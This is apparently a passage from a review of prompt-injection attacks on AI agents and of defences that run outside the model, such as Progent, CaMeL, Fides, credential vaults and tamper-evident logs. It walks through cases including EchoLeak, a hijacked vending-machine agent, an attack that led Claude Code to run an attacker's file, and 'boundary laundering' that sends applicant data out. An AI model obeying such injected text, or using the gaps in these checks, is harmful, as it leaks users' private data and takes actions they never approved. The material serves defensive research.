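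Researchers have demonstrated self-propagating injections across networks of agents, according to Dziemian and colleagues. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which researchers deliberately introduced faults into multi-agent systems. The faults spread further in deeper chains, and blind retries repeated the same errors. The faults weren't necessarily malicious instructions, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about injection. Shah and Kathrotia add that no unified benchmark yet follows an attack through injection, summarizing and storage in memory.

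Zhou, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 7,973 live MCP servers but covered only authentication, so their survey can't show how many servers return manipulated text or change their descriptions after a user approves them. A server could require OAuth, pass every authentication check and still send the agent a harmful instruction.

### Incidents and demonstrations in real products

In 2025, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak showed that a prompt injection can extract data without any action by the user. Cross lists it as CVE-2025-32711. An approval step can't stop such an attack unless it comes before the data leaves.

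OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red got the agent to change prices and cancel other customers' orders. The agent's permissions allowed this because its job was to manage prices and orders. The customers whose orders it cancelled weren't part of the conversation.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI also attacks its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, with automated tools to find and patch exploits before criminals use them. The agent views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser as she would, so a website may not be able to tell an injected action from one she wanted.

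Rehberger's attack on Claude Code worked without telling the model to do anything harmful. In Heaton's account, the user asked the agent to summarize a website that posed as an archive of records. When the site rejected the normal request, the agent tried another way and downloaded a file. It declined to run an unknown program it found there and wrote its own script instead. But it ran the script in the downloaded folder, where the script loaded a file the attacker had prepared.

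This attack is harder to defend against than an ordinary injection. Marking the page as untrusted or training the model to ignore instructions on it wouldn't have been enough, because each step looked like a reasonable way to do what the user had asked.

### Small rates and many exposures

Even the best rates can be too high for an agent that works all day. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the agent encounters n independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

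1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 0.5%, the lowest attack success rate in the contest, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 10% after an agent reads 20 pages or messages containing attacks, and 63% after 200. The traveller's agents may never encounter an attack while booking a single trip, but company B's agent reads listings for all its customers, so it has more chances to encounter one.

The formula can overstate the risk because real exposures aren't fully independent. For Opus 4.6, a first-attempt success rate of 17.8% would imply near-certain success long before the 200th attempt, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks probably failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

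But an average success rate over many attacks can also make an agent look safer than it is, because most of those attacks fail and an attacker would discard them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. An attacker could try hundreds of texts in private and put only the best one in a popular hotel listing. Customers whose agents read that listing would face a risk closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

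Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone isn't enough, and that developers should also restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions.

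## Checks that run outside the model

Even a well-trained model sometimes follows an injected instruction, so in several systems the model proposes each action and ordinary code decides whether the action or disclosure goes ahead. Text on a hotel page that might mislead the model has no effect on code that only compares a recipient with a list.

Progent checks individual tool calls outside the model, CaMeL checks the agent's whole plan, and Fides checks the data the agent handles. A credential vault holds access tokens outside the model and makes calls on the agent's behalf.

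### Progent: rules for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a check between an agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each of which applies to one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. In simplified form, the rules for company C's hotel agent might be:

```text
allow  search_hotels  when city = "Lisbon"
allow  book_room      when price_eur <= 260
forbid book_room      when refundable = false
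```

Progent handles each proposed call as follows:

1. It finds the rules for that tool and puts the "forbid" rules first.
2. It fills in the call's actual arguments and applies the first rule whose conditions hold.
3. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.
4. After blocking a call, it normally gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else. A rule can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

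A non-refundable room for 240 euros meets the conditions of both `book_room` rules, so Progent blocks the booking. It would also block any email, because no rule allows one.

A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Outside text could influence those later proposals, so a separate program, called a solver, compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

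A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Restricting bookings to Hotel Miradouro passes this test, but adding permission to send email fails it and so needs approval, even if an injected instruction has led the policy-writing model to treat the email as necessary.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, without much effect on ordinary tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Both tests simulated a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now old.

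### Settling a choice or widening a grant

Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish between informing a decision and authorizing an action. In their example, a user lets an agent send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, a detail the agent needs to act within that permission. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy in Bob, which would widen the permission. In the Lisbon case, the agent may use a directory to find Hotel Miradouro's address for an enquiry, but an instruction on the hotel's web page does not permit it to add an advertising partner as a recipient.

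Restricting the format of an answer doesn't give its source any authority. Suppose assistant A asks company B whether it may send the traveller's medical details to the hotel, and accepts only yes or no. The answer can't contain a hidden instruction, but a "yes" would still release the details, even though company B has no right to approve that.

The traveller can allow some adaptation in advance. For example, she could let the conference organizer's email determine which hotel to book within her budget, but not add recipients. Progent can't enforce this because it doesn't track where information comes from. A rule that accepts any hotel name would accept one from an advertisement as well as one from the organizer.

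### CaMeL: a plan that outside text can't extend

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does track sources. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the work between two language models and an interpreter:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no web pages or other tool results. It writes a short Python program.
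2. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. The interpreter stores the results in variables that the planning model never sees.
4. When the program needs a fact from a web page, a second model extracts it. This model can't take sensitive actions.
5. The interpreter records which sources each value depends on, and it checks any security policies before each tool call.

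A simplified program for the hotel might be:

```python
page = read_page("https://miradouro.example")
price = extract(page, "total price in euros")

if price <= 260:
    book_room("Hotel Miradouro", price)
```

The page might contain an instruction to email the guest's medical needs, but the program has no step for sending email and the page can't add one. The page can still cause a booking by showing a false price. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because outside text affects which of the planned steps the program takes. A policy could prevent it here by accepting prices only from the hotel's booking service.

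*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares these checks with a sandbox, which restricts the system resources a program can use. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message based on where its contents came from. The paper also criticizes CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make programs hard to verify, and recommends a language designed for security.

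CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to every tool in their tests. MCP lets servers publish these descriptions but doesn't require them to.

### Fides: labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Fides, a system from Microsoft that labels data in two ways. An integrity label shows whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When Fides combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were trusted. Only people allowed to read both may read the result:

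readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For instance, the traveller might let the airline, company B and the hotel see her dates, but let only the airline see her mobility condition. A message containing both could then go only to the airline.

Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, must not depend on untrusted data. A call may send data to a set of recipients R only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers S (R ⊆ S).

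Unlike CaMeL, Fides lets the model plan as it goes. If the model read a web page directly, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. Fides therefore puts such data in a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without reading it. The model can also have an isolated second model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Because such an answer can contain so little text, developers may let it influence a consequential action.

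In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded, but Fides also completed fewer tasks:

| Tasks without an attack | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | Fides with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
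| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With o1, a stronger model at the time, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. But the researchers had marked as untrusted every type of field that an AgentDojo attack targets, so they, unlike a company, could be sure that no attack would arrive through data they had wrongly trusted.

### Credential vaults

A credential vault keeps access tokens from the whole agent, including its harness. Sweeney's central delegation server contains such a vault, and a hotel booking through it would work like this:

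1. The traveller connects her hotel account, and the delegation server stores the credential in its vault.
2. Company C's agent receives a short-lived token that lists the permitted operations. It contains a reference to the stored credential, but not the credential itself.
3. To book a room, the agent sends this token, a signed proof that it holds the matching key, and the operation it wants.
4. The server checks all of these against each other.
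5. The server calls the hotel service with the stored credential.
6. The server returns only the hotel's response to the agent.

Even with a vault, an injected instruction can make the agent book the wrong room. Prompt-injection benchmarks count harmful actions, so they would show little benefit from a vault unless it also restricted the arguments in each call. The vault also adds at least one network request to every call.

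Sweeney describes a competing draft that would give agents refresh tokens, which are long-lived credentials, so the agents could act while the user is offline.

### What the checks cost

*CapLite* (2026), the newest direct comparison of Progent and CaMeL, tested both on 15 small models. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared them on AgentDojo using the code their creators released.

| Result | Progent | CaMeL |
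|---|---|---|
| Small models: successful attacks | 676 | 20 of 13,935 |
| Small models: tokens per run, compared with 28,000 undefended | 63,400 | 93,700 |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed during attacks | 53.6% | 31.0% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks | 60.8% | 29.9% |

CaMeL stopped more attacks but completed far fewer tasks. It was also slow in *ToolFence* (2026), where an average task took 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds with no defence. All three papers present their own defences, which look better when existing ones seem slow or restrictive. However, *AgentSys* (2026), which also proposes a defence, found nearly the same task success for CaMeL on AgentDojo (30.0%) as *SecureClaw* did.

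CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered success on a set of industrial tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the most recent cost comparison for Fides, with agents that operated a computer screen. On 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, Fides cost $76.07 and CaMeL $5.40. Fides probably cost more because it consults its planning model after each step, while CaMeL plans in advance. *SPIDES* (2026) applies similar labels to the parts of a web page and costs $0.37 to $1.42 per task on current models, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

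Newer designs can have much lower overhead. *ToolFence* took 10.3 seconds per task because it calls a language model only when a request doesn't match its prepared rules. *CapLite* used 17,100 tokens per run, fewer than the undefended agent, and no attacks succeeded. But it completed only about as many tasks as CaMeL.

*INFUSE* (2026) provides the main evidence against these systems. It tested adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on five models, and neither clearly reduced attacks. Progent also cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data. The adapted versions worked at the command line, where a single tool can read, change or send almost anything, so narrow rules are hard to write. The result shows that a company can lose the original designs' protection when it adapts them to different software, but it doesn't refute the designs themselves.

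### Separate channels between companies

Two agents can each be safe alone and still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and an attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The attack worked as follows:

1. A database agent returned the records, including the hidden instruction.
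2. The coordinating agent inserted a summary of them into its message to a notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next agent. They prove that any such hierarchy of two or more agents is exposed to it if one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results in their messages.

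Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. If assistant A found the conference venue on a web page, its call might be:

```python
travel_agent_b(
    message="Find a hotel near the address provided.",
    variables={"address": venue_address}
)
```

The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message. The address stays in a variable, and a record of the address's sources accompanies it. Before the call, assistant A's interpreter checks that no part of the message depends on a tool result.

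In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, the extra channel lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark can measure any loss in task success but not any added protection. The researchers warn that attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

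All the agents in these tests ran the same software. When the agents belong to different companies, assistant A can check its own message but can't see what company B does with the variables. A2A can carry the address as structured data, but it doesn't require company B to hide the address from its planning model. If company B's software pastes the text and the structured data into one prompt, the protection is lost.

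Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent has only one caller and that the agent treats this caller as its user. If several companies use company C's agent, the agent must start afresh for each caller or keep track of what its history contains. Otherwise, an old result from one conversation could act as an instruction in the next. Company C also needs its own permission checks, since a dishonest caller could write a harmful request in the trusted channel.

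### Tracing the mobility condition

Suppose assistant A uses Fides-style labels and stores the mobility condition with the airline as its only permitted outside reader.

| Step | What happens to the condition | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller mentions it | A's harness labels it "airline only" | Company A, if the label is correct |
| A saves it to memory | The label has to stay attached | Company A |
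| A asks company B for a flight | The condition stays in a variable, outside the message | Company A |
| B reports that the hotel needs medical details | A's harness blocks a reply containing them | Company A |
| A writes to the airline | A's harness allows the message | Company A |
| The airline stores or forwards it | The label may travel with it | The airline alone; company A's enforcement ends |

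The message to the airline contains the booking reference, which came from company B and is untrusted. Fides can allow this as long as the recipient and the decision to write came from trusted information. Assistant A should therefore get the airline's contact address from a trusted directory. Otherwise, company B could supply the address of someone posing as the airline.

These labels also catch some disclosures that a search for certain words would miss. If assistant A's model has read the condition, every later sentence it writes inherits the "airline only" label, including a request for "a room without stairs". A's harness would block this request to the hotel, even though the request doesn't mention the condition. If the condition stays in a variable that the model doesn't read, it can't prompt the model to make that request.

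Once the message reaches the airline, the label helps only if the airline's software keeps and enforces it. The airline might discard a field it doesn't recognize, or it might take "airline" to include the contractor that provides wheelchairs. Assistant A can't detect either from outside. Withholding the condition from company B and the hotel is therefore safer than sending it to them with a label.

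The trace misses an earlier disclosure if assistant A uses another company's hosted model. Zhou and Zhang point out that sending data to a hosted service is itself a disclosure. The traveller would have to allow it, or company A would have to process the condition on its own systems.

### Earlier disclosures and new resources

A check on one message can also miss what the recipient already knows. Suppose assistant A told company B last spring that the traveller needs extra time to change planes, and now mentions that she wants a hotel with a lift. Together, the two details suggest her condition. Zhou and Zhang describe GAAP, a system that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which could help an assistant catch such combinations. But assistant A's history wouldn't include what her other assistants have told company B.

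A task can also give an agent new powers. For example, a hotel booking might come with a login that can change the traveller's stored payment details. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that permission to buy something doesn't determine what the agent may do with it. In their example, an agent has permission to spend $20 on a computer with read-only access. The payment is valid and the provider delivers, but the computer comes with administrator rights.

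They propose the following procedure for anything that brings new authority, including accounts and other agents:

1. The agent proposes the purchase or registration.
2. The system reserves any money it needs.
3. It sends the request to the provider.
4. It holds the result in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. It checks with the provider what the new resource can do.
6. It activates the resource only if its powers fit the user's limits.

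Even then, the agent receives only a reference, and another program checks each use. The price of an action is a poor guide to how much authority it grants, because a login may still work after a refund, and an agent could register several helpers for free.

In tests with prepared sequences of events, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with software containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts started an unauthorized container. These tests show that the rules work on cases the researchers anticipated. The rules depend on accurate information from the provider and on every use passing through the checking program. For example, a hotel that sends a working password straight to company C's agent would bypass the quarantine.

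### Records whenever state moves

If the hotel learns of the condition anyway, someone has to find out where the limit failed. Ordinary logs show which tools an agent called, but not whether a summary dropped a label. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record at eight kinds of transfer:

- reading outside data;
- assembling the model's context;
- compacting the context;
- writing to memory;
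- consolidating memories;
- taking an action;
- rolling back to an earlier state;
- delegating to another agent.

For the handoff to company B, the record would include the task, the sources and labels of the data, the permissions passed on and the result that came back. The agent can't edit the log, and each record contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can change or remove an entry without being detected.

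Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 runs, half of which contained deliberate faults such as a dropped limit or a reused approval. The full records revealed 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, compared with 23.3% for a standard tracing format and 16.7% for a log of tool calls. Basic record-keeping took 12.5 to 81.6 millionths of a second per transfer, and records averaged 524 bytes. Checks that need a language model, such as whether a reworded limit still has the same meaning, take longer.

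The detection rate was high partly because the researchers chose faults that their records could capture. They also tested only one harness. Companies A, B and C would each hold part of the evidence, and company A can't force company B to record a handoff honestly. The logs need protection too, since a full transcript would contain the mobility condition. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which are hard to guess without a secret key, and restricting access to the full text.

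### Objections and replies

If Progent's first policy is too broad, the solver will prevent it from being broadened further but won't detect the original mistake. Shi and colleagues therefore let users and companies add permanent rules that no task policy can override. The traveller could use one to forbid any single purchase above 600 euros. The researchers also tested attacks on the model that writes the policies, with every expansion approved automatically, and the attack success rate rose only slightly.

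An untrusted label can spread from one web page to an agent's whole conversation, and the checks then block useful work. The fall from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks shows how serious this can be. Keeping data in variables recovered more than a third of the loss. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately, so that one web page doesn't determine the label of everything else. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that go further: Prudentia plans around the restrictions from the start, and APPA continues blocked work in isolated branches. These methods reduce the problem, but someone still has to decide when a label can safely be relaxed.

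**Plans that depend on outside data.** An agent can't always plan its steps before reading outside data. Costa and colleagues classify over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as data-dependent, meaning the right steps depend on what the agent finds. Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of CaMeL's failed tasks to its fixed plans. In some cases, an agent returned data for the wrong dates and the caller's program used it without detecting the error. Similarly, a hotel agent might return a room for 10 to 12 March when the traveller needs one from the 9th.

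The usual reply is to let outside data determine which steps the assistant takes from a short approved list. This works for the hotel search, where assistant A can plan in advance to compare dates and prices and ask the traveller if nothing fits. But a request to "do whatever the organizer's email says" would require either broad permission or repeated questions.

**Side channels.** Information can leak without appearing in a message. If assistant A rejects every hotel without a lift, company B may guess why. Fides doesn't track leaks of this kind or leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks because preventing them would mean blocking nearly every visible action after an agent has read something private. CaMeL's interpreter also misses some cases in which an untrusted condition affects a value indirectly, and multi-CaMeL has the same flaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues want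 to fix this in the interpreter. A formal model called LLMbda offers stronger guarantees for programs that follow its rules.

Some channels bypass the check. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it can't control tools built into the agent, so developers have to add it to the agent's own code to control those tools. Shah and Kathrotia also leave unlogged channels as an open problem. A company can reduce the risk by blocking all network access except through the checked route, but only on its own systems.
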